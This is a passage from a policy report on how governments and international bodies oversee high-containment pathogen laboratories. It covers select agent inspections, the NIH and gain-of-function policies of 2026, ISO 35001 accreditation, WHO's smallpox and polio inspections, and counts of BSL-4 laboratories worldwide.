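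Each institution appoints a Responsible Official with the authority to act for it and the duty to make sure it complies. The institution must inspect every registered space at least once a year, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* describes what the official should check: safety equipment, security barriers, the accuracy of the inventory, emergency arrangements and training. The official should also consider whether the containment level suits the work, and whether people follow colleagues through controlled doors without recording their own entry. Someone who is in the building every week is more likely to notice that habit than a visiting inspector. But the official works for the institution being inspected, a weakness that institutional biosafety committees share.

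Nobody may handle a select agent until the government has approved them by name. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of each person to check for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious criminal record. Some agents, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, belong to a more dangerous subset called Tier 1. Institutions that hold these must also place three physical barriers around the agent, install an intrusion alarm and run a programme to judge whether staff remain suitable for the work.

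The institution writes three plans, covering biosafety, security and incident response. According to GAO, federal officials receive the biosafety plan at registration and at each renewal, and the institution must review it every year and test it with drills. The institution also keeps an inventory of everything in long-term storage, and may generally transfer an agent only to another registered holder, with prior approval. In principle, the government therefore knows where every legal stock of a select agent is. But the inventory counts vials, so a thief could take a few drops from one and grow a new culture without changing the count. People who guard model weights have a similar problem, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

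### Inspection and enforcement

Inspectors for the Federal Select Agent Program work from standard checklists, which the Program publishes so that laboratories can prepare. The Program's *Preparing for Inspection* lists 37 of them, on subjects ranging from BSL-4 suit laboratories to training records. Several are for institutions that only store agents, because storage alone brings an institution under the regulations. The checklists draw on the regulations and on recognised standards such as the BMBL, so inspectors check holders of select agents against a manual that is otherwise advisory.

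Inspectors call a failure to comply a "departure." The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* (version archived in 2020) sorts departures into three grades and gives examples of each.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat to health or security, or a sign that the whole system needs improvement | Agents in an unregistered room; access for someone the government has not approved; an inventory too inaccurate to show whether anything is missing |
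| Moderate | A potential threat that will probably lead to harm or worse departures if nobody corrects it | Staff not following the procedure for putting on and taking off protective equipment; no annual inspection by the institution; a false ceiling that an intruder could get past without special tools |
| Low | Unlikely to be an immediate threat, but below good practice | Inadequate warning signs; no annual drill; copying errors in the inventory |

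The grades give little indication of how hard a departure is to detect, and an inspector will notice a missing sign more easily than careless glove removal. The Program treats repetition as an aggravating factor, so a laboratory that keeps making the same minor mistake can face enforcement.

The institution normally receives its inspection report within about 30 days, or about 10 days for the most urgent findings. It then has 30 days to correct all departures from the regulations. If these are numerous, serious or repeated, the Program may offer a corrective action plan, which requires the institution to follow an agreed timetable and file progress reports. Participation is voluntary, but refusing is probably unwise because the offer comes in a letter inviting the institution to "show cause".

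An immediate action order is a faster response to dangerous conditions. It can stop work with one agent, in one room or by one investigator while the rest of the institution keeps running. Many of the Program's examples of such conditions are failures of barriers that engineers test, such as a BSL-3 laboratory without inward airflow, a required exhaust filter that has failed certification, or an autoclave that doesn't work. If a room holds a select agent, a failed test can therefore be legal grounds for closing it.

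Suspension applies to the whole institution and requires an imminent danger to health or security. All work with select agents stops, and the Program refers the case to outside investigators, but the institution may keep its stocks in secure storage. The government therefore leaves the material in the care of an institution whose safety or security it has just found inadequate, presumably because moving a large collection of pathogens at short notice has its own risks. Revocation is for institutions that are unwilling or unable to comply and that the Program cannot trust even with storage. Officials can also refer a case for civil penalties, or to the FBI if they suspect a crime.

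These graduated sanctions are useful because they give inspectors options between writing a report and shutting down a laboratory. If closure were the only sanction, a regulator would probably hesitate to use it against a laboratory that the country needed in an epidemic.

### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

NIH has proposed to bring much more research under federal rules, though not under federal inspection. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, contains a draft policy to replace its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids. Those guidelines cover genetically altered tuberculosis bacteria but not the natural bacteria, which cause the same disease. The draft covers both. It would apply to any biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural pathogens, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins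 or prions. However, according to a table of changes published with the draft (NIH, 2026), the policy would no longer cover modified plants, or plant pathogens that don't make people ill.

If an institution received even one NIH grant, for any purpose, the policy would cover all such research there, whoever paid for it. The policy would still not cover the privately funded tuberculosis company.

Before starting any covered research, an institution would need NIH to approve its written assurance of compliance. Approval would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. At present, institutions only register their biosafety committees and send yearly updates. The assurance would work much like a licence, except that it would cover the institution instead of a particular laboratory and would be binding through the funding agreement. NIH's duties under the draft include approving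 assurances and reviewing serious incidents, but not inspecting laboratories. Every institution with BSL-3 or BSL-4 research would have to appoint a biological safety officer, who would carry out periodic inspections.

The draft sorts research into tiers by who must approve it:

- NIH and the institution's biosafety committee would both have to approve higher-risk or poorly understood research. This includes work with emerging, newly designed or animal-borne agents for which nobody has yet set a risk group or containment level.
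- The committee alone would approve most other research that carries significant risk.
- One member or a small group could approve lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, such as work with natural risk group 2 agents or well-characterised cell lines. The current guidelines do not permit this.

The biosafety levels give little guidance on these unclassified agents. The institution would have to petition NIH and wait for a decision before starting work with them. NIH's definition of a novel organism includes those that researchers generate using synthetic biology together with artificial intelligence.

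The draft would also loosen some controls. Committees currently need NIH's permission to lower the containment level for any project. Under the draft, they could decide on risk group 2 agents themselves and would need permission only for the first request involving a group 3 or 4 agent. NIH would publish its decision, and committees could then approve the same lower level without asking NIH. This is a sensible way to use a small number of federal experts, as long as committees recognise when their experiment differs from the one NIH considered.

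The draft would require institutions to notify NIH within 24 hours of any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, even an equipment failure in which the backup worked, and to post the final report on a public website. For near misses, it proposes a separate national centre that would collect confidential, voluntary accounts. NIH could not use these accounts for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. People tend to conceal small mistakes that could lose them a grant, so it is a good idea for a body other than the enforcer to collect these reports.

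In March 2026, before the draft appeared, ABSA International (2026), which represents biosafety professionals, urged NIH to separate its own compliance expectations from what it leaves to local oversight, and to avoid duplicating or contradicting other rules. The draft partly addresses duplication, since it would let research that another federal agency also regulates proceed under that agency's oversight once the research had the necessary approvals.

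Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the earliest date is about June 2027. NIH may still change the draft substantially, because it also asked whether risk groups remain useful as a starting point.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada also regulates by pathogen but covers far more of them. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, an organisation generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with any human pathogen in risk group 2 or above, whether it is publicly or privately funded. The tuberculosis company would need one. Licence holders must meet the Canadian Biosafety Standard, so the standard's requirements for sealed rooms and simulated fan failures are binding, unlike the BMBL's recommendations. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency regulates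 animal pathogens.

In Great Britain the main authority is the Health and Safety Executive, the general regulator of workplace safety. An employer must notify it before using dangerous pathogens at a site for the first time. British rules sort work with genetically modified microbes into four classes, and an employer needs the regulator's consent before starting work in the upper two. Listed animal pathogens, such as foot-and-mouth virus, require a licence.

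Australia comes closest to certifying the room itself. Its Gene Technology Regulator certifies facilities for work with genetically modified organisms at physical containment levels 1 to 4. It licenses the riskier experiments separately, so certification alone does not permit them. This system does not cover natural pathogens, but a separate scheme registers the holders of those the government considers most attractive as weapons.

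All three countries apply at least some of their controls regardless of who funds the work. The United States controls work on unlisted pathogens mainly through grant conditions, which a laboratory can avoid by finding other funding.

### A Level 4 laboratory in Saskatoon

The Vaccine and Infectious Disease Organization (VIDO), a research institute at the University of Saskatchewan, is now taking a laboratory through the Canadian process. It already had a large containment level 3 building, which cost C$144 million. In WCVM Today, a university news site, a former director celebrated that building's certification after a decade of planning, design and construction.

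The University of Saskatchewan's *New $8.1 million funding for VIDO will protect Canadians and our animals* announced the grant that began the laboratory's upgrade to containment level 4 (CL4). The money came from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, a public body that funds research facilities. The laboratory became part of a wider centre for pandemic research, with a vaccine factory and housing for animals from bats to bison. According to CKOM, a Saskatoon radio station, higher construction costs and inflation raised the budget from about $66 million to nearly $100 million.

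CKOM reported that VIDO had finished the renovations and was installing the last two pieces of equipment while its staff worked out strict operating procedures with the Public Health Agency and the Food Inspection Agency. The next step would be commissioning, in which engineers test the containment systems before a laboratory opens.

The federal agencies make their decision at the end. Global News' *Saskatoon’s VIDO expecting high containment lab certification next year* (June 2026) reported that VIDO expected certification in 2027. In September, VIDO's *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026) described the laboratory as not yet operational and said that no CL4 research can begin until the facilities meet federal requirements for handling pathogens and toxins. Once open, it will be the only CL4 research facility in Canada outside government.

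Developing the procedures together with the regulators can save money, because changing a document is much cheaper than rebuilding a wall after a failed inspection. But the agencies will then judge procedures they helped to write, and they will decide after nearly all the money has been spent, with three levels of government among the funders. Nothing suggests that this has affected the agencies' judgement in Saskatoon. Still, designers of similar schemes should expect pressure to approve a finished building, and might want formal decisions at earlier stages too.

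### GAO's comparison of ten G20 members

In February 2026 GAO published a comparison of US biosafety and biosecurity documents with those of ten other G20 members, including the African Union and the European Union. (Biosafety covers accidents, and biosecurity covers theft and deliberate misuse.) GAO drew ten components of good practice from the BMBL, such as risk assessment, training and inventory management, and asked eight experts to check them. It then collected each member's laws, regulations, policies and guidelines, with help from the Law Library of Congress and the members' officials. One analyst compared the texts and rated each component as comparable, somewhat comparable or not comparable, and a second reviewed the ratings.

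| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The members' documents covered theft less thoroughly than accidents. GAO found no comparable or somewhat comparable language on a biosecurity programme in the documents of Japan, South Africa or the United Kingdom. It also found none on inventory management in the documents of those three countries or the African Union.

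GAO made a second comparison for high-risk agents and research, using nine components from the extra precautions in the US select agent rules and in policies on research open to misuse. Canada had comparable language for seven components, and Australia and China for six each. Australia's documents did not require laboratories to submit a biosafety plan for high-risk agents to federal officials for approval, and China's did not address security checks on people with access.

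The scores do not rank countries by safety. Japan scored zero because the general biosafety rules GAO found there apply only to genetically modified organisms, and GAO excluded documents with such a narrow scope. Japanese officials said research institutes generally take those rules into account for other organisms too. Some governments may also keep their rules on high-risk agents secret.

GAO did not assess whether anyone implements or enforces the documents, or whether one country's approach is better than another's. It also counted laws and voluntary guidelines alike. The first comparison measured countries against an American advisory manual, so a country could match all ten components without imposing any requirements on its laboratories. The study is good evidence that governments broadly agree on what a careful laboratory does, but it doesn't show which governments check that laboratories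 do it.

### Approving the room and approving the experiment

A government can be satisfied with a laboratory and still object to an experiment proposed there. On 20 July 2026, for example, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how it might evolve.

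The policy defines dangerous research by seven possible outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, making it resistant to useful drugs, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban covers research that aims at, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, provided the result could seriously harm society.

This definition does not depend on biosafety level. A team that wanted to make an avian influenza virus spread through the air between mammals would be ineligible for federal money even if it had a registered laboratory, vetted staff and perfect airflow test results. A team testing a drug against natural Ebola virus would need a BSL-4 laboratory and select agent registration, but it could be eligible for funding unless its method was likely to produce a resistant virus.

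Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work meets or might meet the definition. For borderline work, the scientist and a review group at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan for keeping it out of the prohibited category. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not produce a dangerous result, not just make producing one safer. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If the work later appears to meet the definition, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

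An inspector can enforce a list of pathogens by reading labels and testing samples, but enforcing a rule about outcomes requires someone to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The policy's test is whether experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts may well disagree about that. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raises no concern, to discourage convenient answers. However, an outcome rule can cover a dangerous modification of an organism that is not on any list.

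The objections come mostly from scientists who think good laboratories are a better answer than a ban. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). He would rather invest in facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. ASM also considers the policy's research categories too broad and warns that ending research in them would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Under the policy, however, reviewers should weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

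Better facilities would address much of the concern about accidents, but they would not stop dangerous knowledge from spreading through journal articles. The policy counts information hazards among the harms to consider, and this is its strongest reason for assessing some experiments separately from the laboratories that house them. An AI experiment that produced a dangerous, easily copied method would raise the same problem.

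The new policy leaves the select agent regulations in force, so some projects need both kinds of approval. Those regulations already restrict a small set of experiments, for which even a registered laboratory needs prior permission. The Federal Select Agent Program treats possessing the product of such an experiment without approval as a serious departure from the regulations.

Rules about experiments have been much less stable than rules about laboratory facilities. In August 2024, *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken 2024) listed as an option for Congress waiting to see how agencies carried out a new policy on risky research published that May. The US health department never implemented that policy, because an executive order of May 2025 called for its revision or replacement. A July 2026 policy replaced it, along with earlier policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Funding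 agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review groups. The executive order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research stays in place until the guidance and the review body exist.

The ban covers only federal funding, and the policy notes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for privately funded work of this kind in their own laboratories and report it every year, but the policy only encourages them to prevent or stop it. For institutions without federal funding, the policy only strongly encourages equivalent oversight and warns that declining to set it up may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding.

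## Accreditation, international standards and international inspection

A licence applies only in the country that issued it. If a laboratory wants to import a virus or get money from a foreign donor, a supplier or donor that does not know its national regulator cannot easily check how well it is run. International trade handles the same problem, for goods such as medical devices, with shared standards, private bodies that check whether organisations meet them, and other bodies that check those private bodies. High-containment laboratories can use this system too, though few have done so in full.

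### The accreditation chain

Suppose a BSL-3 laboratory wants to show a foreign partner that it manages its risks well. It adopts ISO 35001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and pays a certification body to audit the laboratory. It might also pay an inspection body to examine its ventilation or alarms. The partner may never have heard of either company, so a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses whether they are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies from different countries also assess one another.

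| Organisation under assessment | Who assesses it | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Certification body | ISO 35001 |
| Inspection body | National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Certification body | National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| National accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Garbuglia and colleagues note that European Union law requires each member state to name a single national accreditation body. This presumably makes it harder for a certifier to seek out a lenient accreditor.

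Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) oversaw accreditation internationally for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) oversaw it for certification. A laboratory's ISO 35001 certificate and its ventilation inspection report therefore came under separate mutual recognition agreements. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both organisations and combined their agreements into one. Existing accreditations remain valid, and accreditation bodies still evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. The change should make the system easier to understand, but it doesn't add a check on laboratories.

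Only the certifier examines the laboratory closely. The bodies above it assess whether other organisations are fit to do their jobs. The foreign partner therefore depends heavily on the few days that an auditor, paid by the laboratory, spent on site. An accreditation body can discipline a certifier for being too generous only if it discovers the problem.

### What ISO 35001 requires

ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019) applies to almost any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials. "Biorisk" covers both accidents and deliberate acts such as theft. According to CDC (2024), the standard is voluntary and derives from a 2011 European workshop agreement, CWA 15793.

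The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation pursues its objectives. The system runs in a repeating cycle of four steps:

- **Plan:** the organisation identifies hazards and threats, assesses the risks, chooses measures to reduce them and sets objectives.
- **Do:** it carries out the plan, which includes training staff, maintaining equipment and keeping an inventory.
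- **Check:** it monitors the results, audits itself, and has its managers review the whole system.
- **Act:** it corrects the causes of incidents and failures, and changes the plan.

Much of the document concerns the people in charge, with separate clauses on the roles of top management, senior management, scientific managers, a biorisk management committee and a biorisk adviser. Other clauses cover worker health, personnel reliability, suppliers, physical security, waste, transport and emergency exercises.

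The standard leaves the choice of precautions largely to the laboratory. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, a survey of high-containment laboratories and their oversight, explains that the standard does not focus on hardware or prescribe specific practices. It is therefore compatible with any country's biosafety law, and laboratories in countries without such a law can also follow it. As with WHO's flexible manual, the drawback is that two laboratories can both comply while taking quite different precautions.

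ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) provides 139 pages of guidance, including annexes on design and construction and on extra controls for high-risk work. It adds no requirements to the biorisk management standard, so a laboratory could conform to the standard without following the guidance.

### Auditing a management system and testing a room

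Suppose a BSL-4 room fails its pressure decay test because a door seal leaks. An auditor asks whether the laboratory has a procedure for the test, whether staff followed it, and what managers did about the result. If they stopped work and ordered a repair, the auditor may well count this as evidence that the management system works. A laboratory whose rooms are properly sealed could fail the same audit if nobody investigates incidents.

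An ISO 35001 certificate does not show that a room is airtight, because the auditor does not measure leakage. Any limit on leakage comes from national rules or from the laboratory's own risk assessment. The standard has a clause on commissioning, but an auditor who checks that a laboratory commissioned its building relies on measurements made by others.

Audits are more useful for detecting human failings, such as lapsed training or staff who never report needlesticks. There is little evidence, however, that such audits reduce accidents. *Worth the risk?* (Morris, 2024), an article on New Zealand's laboratories, cites research suggesting that safety management systems improve safety performance, but that research concerned occupational safety in general, not the escape of pathogens.

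Morris also describes a study in which Bowolaksono and colleagues assessed 11 Indonesian university laboratories with a checklist of 202 items from ISO 35001. The laboratories scored lowest on performance evaluation, mainly because most had never audited their own systems. This is worrying because an audit is how a laboratory would learn that its other procedures are not being followed.

Few laboratories have sought certification. Morris, relying on one expert's account, reported in 2024 that only Indonesia listed ISO 35001 as a certifiable standard. The 2025 RAND commentary *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* said that none of the dozens of laboratories mapped by the King's College London project had signed up to the standard. In September 2026 Garbuglia and colleagues found that some European countries still had no accredited body to carry out the audits, and that national authorities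 generally did not require a certificate before authorising a laboratory.

These facts probably reinforce one another. Laboratories have little reason to pay for a certificate that no regulator asks for, and without demand from laboratories, certifiers have little reason to train auditors. Morris reports that some Australian laboratories have adopted parts of the standard without seeking a certificate. They may get much of the internal benefit, but outsiders have to rely on the laboratories' own claims about what they have adopted.

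### Where accreditation is compulsory

Under regulations that China's State Council issued in 2004, BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must have accreditation from the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) to operate. Accredited laboratories receive a biosafety certificate that lasts five years. CNAS accredited the Wuhan Institute of Virology's BSL-4 laboratory in January 2017, but the laboratory also needed the health authorities' approval before it could begin experiments on the most dangerous pathogens.

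The Chinese system has one step fewer than ISO 35001 certification, because CNAS assesses the laboratory directly instead of assessing a company that certifies it. China's national biosafety standard also includes engineering requirements, such as a limit on leakage from BSL-4 rooms, so CNAS accreditation provides evidence about walls and ducts that an ISO 35001 certificate does not. Because CNAS is the only assessor, a laboratory cannot choose a more lenient one, but it also has no alternative if CNAS is slow or makes a mistake.

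In the United States, ABSA International accredits high-containment laboratories that choose to apply. No federal law requires them to, and accreditation does not replace registration for select agents. Garbuglia and colleagues list ABSA alongside bodies such as UKAS and CNAS, but ABSA is a professional association without a comparable national role. Its programme may be most valuable for laboratories outside the federal system, such as the privately funded tuberculosis company's, but a careless company is unlikely to apply.

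### The lack of a general inspectorate

No organisation inspects BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, and according to RAND, no international body has a mandate to collect information about them. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, has a small secretariat and no inspectors. Its members are supposed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories in annual reports. King's College London found that between 78 and 92 of the about 185 members submitted reports each year from 2017 to 2021, and that only 35–40% of those countries made them public.

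WHO also organises voluntary reviews of how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. Biosafety and biosecurity together make up one of the 19 subjects reviewed, and the reviewers assess national arrangements, not individual laboratories. International oversight goes further for the viruses that cause smallpox and polio. Countries have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, so a laboratory accident could bring back a disease they spent decades eliminating.

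### Smallpox

Only the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk, may keep variola virus, which causes smallpox. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, a 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, requires both sites to be inspected every two years. Independent experts from several countries carry out the inspections, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. A WHO committee set up in 1999 also oversees all research with the live virus.

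The inspection of CDC in May 2017 lasted five days (WHO, 2018). The team spent one day on the containment laboratory, its mechanical systems, the virus store and an isolation hospital. Only two inspectors could enter the long-term store. Two representatives of VECTOR observed the visit but did not attend the inspectors' private discussions or the presentation of results.

The inspectors organised their work around the headings of CWA 15793, but they did not judge whether CDC conformed to it. They graded problems from priority 1, where improvement is advisable, to priority 3, where the laboratory must act immediately. They found nothing at priority 3 and concluded that the repository met international levels of biosafety and biosecurity. Some of their findings were quite specific:

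- An air-hose coupling on the protective suits had repeatedly trapped workers' gloves. CDC was replacing it, so the inspectors closed that finding from the previous visit.
- Trainers were not consistently signing training records, which the inspectors rated priority 2.
- The team asked for evidence that fumigation of the isolation hospital worked but did not receive it, so that finding stayed open.

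WHO schedules these visits during the annual shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, so that inspectors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. But the inspectors then see nobody at work. The previous team had therefore asked CDC to keep recordings of laboratory practice, and in 2017 the inspectors chose archived video of a material transfer and compared it with the written procedure. This is a sensible partial remedy, though staff who know they are being filmed may take more care than usual.

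The inspectors have little formal power. WHO asked CDC for an action plan within 30 days, but said that CDC remained responsible for safety. WHO cannot fine either repository or shut it down. It applies pressure mainly by publishing the report and checking on the next visit whether the laboratory fixed the problems.

Inspections have also fallen behind schedule. WHO lists inspections of VECTOR in early 2019 and October 2023, with none in between, and a gap at CDC from 2019 to 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of the delay. The list may also be incomplete, because the 2017 report mentions a 2013 inspection that is not on it.

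Even so, the arrangement has survived serious political strain. WHO's experts visited VECTOR in November 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *U.S. Withdrawal from WHO Signals Shift in Global Health and Biodefense Posture*), yet WHO inspected CDC that April and May. WHO reported no issues that required immediate correction and again requested an action plan. Each country has a reason to keep admitting inspectors, because a refusal would give the other an excuse to do the same, but few other laboratories have such an obvious counterpart.

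### Poliovirus

Poliovirus is a much harder case because many vaccine factories and research laboratories need it. Independent commissioners declared wild poliovirus type 2 eradicated in 2015 and type 3 in 2019, so those wild viruses could now return mainly from laboratories and factories. Garbuglia and colleagues report that a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released type 3 into waste water in 2014.

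In its poliovirus containment plan, WHO asks countries to destroy unneeded stocks of the virus and confine the rest to a small number of "poliovirus-essential facilities". Like ISO 35001, the plan drew on CWA 15793, but it also specifies physical safeguards, such as wastewater treatment. It even covers vaccination in the surrounding population, since a leak is less dangerous where nearly everyone has been vaccinated.

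Each country that hosts poliovirus facilities appoints a national authority for containment, whose auditors inspect them. A facility first receives a certificate of participation, which admits it to the scheme. It then receives an interim certificate when it meets some of the requirements and has a plan for the rest, and a full certificate of containment when it meets them all. The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, an independent panel, reviews the national authority's recommendation at each stage. Full certificates expire after a few years, and auditors inspect the facility again before then.

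In the poliovirus scheme, national auditors visit the site and the international commission judges their findings, mostly from documents, whereas WHO's own teams do both jobs for smallpox. Splitting the work is cheaper and easier for governments to accept, and it suits a scheme with dozens of facilities. But it depends on each country's willingness to criticise its own laboratories and vaccine manufacturers, some of which the government may own.

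Certification has been slow. In 2018 the World Health Assembly urged countries to have their facilities apply for the first certificate by the end of 2019. In the early 2020s most participating facilities still held only that certificate, which shows that a facility has entered the process but not that its containment is adequate. The Assembly has no direct means of punishing countries that miss its deadlines.

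### The 2026 proposal for an international auditor

Garbuglia and colleagues propose extending international scrutiny to high-containment laboratories in general. They recommend considering an independent supranational body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with experts in engineering, biosafety, national security and microbiology. It would evaluate whether laboratory buildings are resilient, what work is done in them, and whether there is enough money to maintain them. They argue mainly that no existing certification system has the authority to verify a building's structural integrity or examine a laboratory's specific activities in detail.

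Their article presents the idea briefly and does not answer objections. The most serious is probably sovereignty, since governments would have to let foreigners judge national laboratories, perhaps including military ones. King's College London calls a single powerful body "intellectually appealing" but a long-term project that would take a great deal of political capital and might fail. The IAEA comparison doesn't remove this difficulty, because the agency's compulsory inspections mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its safety reviews are closer to a laboratory audit, but they generally happen by invitation.

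King's College London suggests starting with voluntary peer reviews. The International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, whose members come from 11 countries, could conduct them by auditing laboratories against ISO 35001. These audits would be more credible abroad than a national regulator's certificate, and they could begin without a new treaty. WHO could also organise peer reviews or, in the longer term, oversee laboratories directly. However, the countries with the weakest oversight may be the last to volunteer.

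Concerns about confidentiality helped defeat one plan for international inspection. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added on-site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. WHO partly addresses these concerns in its smallpox inspections by limiting access to the most sensitive areas and editing its reports before publication. Openness can also benefit laboratories. King's College London argues that transparency is the best antidote to disinformation, and cites Russia's unfounded claims in 2022 that Ukrainian public health laboratories were developing weapons. But excluding military laboratories from inspection would leave a large gap, and governments might never agree to an inspectorate that insisted on entering them.

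The cost of the visits depends on how many laboratories the body covers. King's College London counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories as operational in 2023. Visiting each of them once every two years would mean about 26 visits a year, which seems affordable. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one estimate of roughly 3,500 BSL-3 laboratories. The same schedule for those would mean about 1,750 visits a year, so the body would probably have to rely on national inspectors, as the poliovirus scheme does. Repairs could cost laboratories far more than the visits. King's College London proposes that existing international funding programmes help laboratories in low-income countries adopt ISO 35001, and laboratories that could not afford to fix the problems an auditor found would need similar help.

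An international auditor would also need an agreed standard. Countries disagree about the biosafety level required for diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, which causes a severe tick-borne disease. Garbuglia and colleagues report that Germany, France and Italy recommend BSL-4, the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. An auditor that applied each country's rules could pass three laboratories that handle the same samples with very different precautions. If it applied a single rule, it would overrule some national governments on a scientific question they have already considered.

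RAND's commentary proposes compulsory international reporting of laboratory accidents, with voluntary assessments of laboratories every other year. Governments might accept this more readily than compulsory inspection, because they would not have to admit anyone to a laboratory against their will. However, the reliability of the reports would depend on the laboratories and governments that wrote them.

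## The worldwide growth of maximum-containment laboratories

Published totals for the world's BSL-4 laboratories range from 43 to 110. No international body keeps a register, so researchers compile their own lists and differ on what to include.

### How many there are

Global BioLabs, a mapping project run from King's College London and George Mason University, explains its counts in the most detail. Its researchers merged earlier lists, searched websites and scientific papers, contacted the laboratories to check details, and asked outside experts to review the results. They found 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries in 2021 and 69 in 27 countries by early 2023, according to King's College London. Both totals include laboratories that did not yet exist. In the 2023 count, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

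Garbuglia and colleagues report two very different totals for BSL-4 laboratories. In a 2025 mapping study in the *Journal of Public Health*, Muluneh and colleagues counted 110 in 34 countries. WHO counted 43, but Garbuglia and colleagues give no date or definition for that figure.

Some of the confusion comes from counting countries that have only planned laboratories. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) put the 51 operating laboratories in 27 countries, but the 27 included Brazil and Côte d'Ivoire, which had none in operation. In February 2026 GAO, using the Global BioLabs online map, reported that 19 countries and Taiwan had operating laboratories and that four countries were planning or building them. That is at most 24 places, fewer than the 27 reported in 2023, perhaps because some plans had lapsed.

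American figures from 2007 and 2008 seem to conflict even more, but most of the difference comes from counting laboratories that were under construction or of unconfirmed status. The Federation of American Scientists listed 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, Gronvall and colleagues listed 11, and GAO listed five. Garbuglia and colleagues find this disagreement worrying, because laboratories should regularly report to the government which select agents they hold. The list of 12 included three laboratories under construction and two of unconfirmed status, and the list of 11 included four under construction. Without these, both lists come to seven, compared with GAO's five.

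The gap between 69 and 110 is harder to explain, but much of it is in Europe. Muluneh and colleagues placed 46% of their 110 laboratories, or about 51, in WHO's European Region, while Global BioLabs found 26 in Europe. WHO's region also includes Central Asia, which has few BSL-4 laboratories, so Europe seems to account for about 25 of the 41 extra laboratories.

One possible reason the counts differ is that Muluneh and colleagues split up sites that Global BioLabs counted once. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* describes eight facilities in the European Union with at least 20 subunits between them, so counting subunits would have more than doubled the total. Institutions can also share a site. The 2012 list by Shurtleff and colleagues gives a single entry to a public health agency and a defence laboratory at Porton Down in England.

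Countries also define maximum containment differently. Global BioLabs used WHO's criteria, which concern work with risk group 4 pathogens. Garbuglia and colleagues write that Kyrgyzstan established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian support, but Kyrgyzstan is not among the 27 countries on the Global BioLabs list. Some of the increase from 59 to 69 may come from wider coverage. According to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity*, the mapping team still hoped in 2021 to add laboratories that work only on animal diseases, and the 2023 data include seven.

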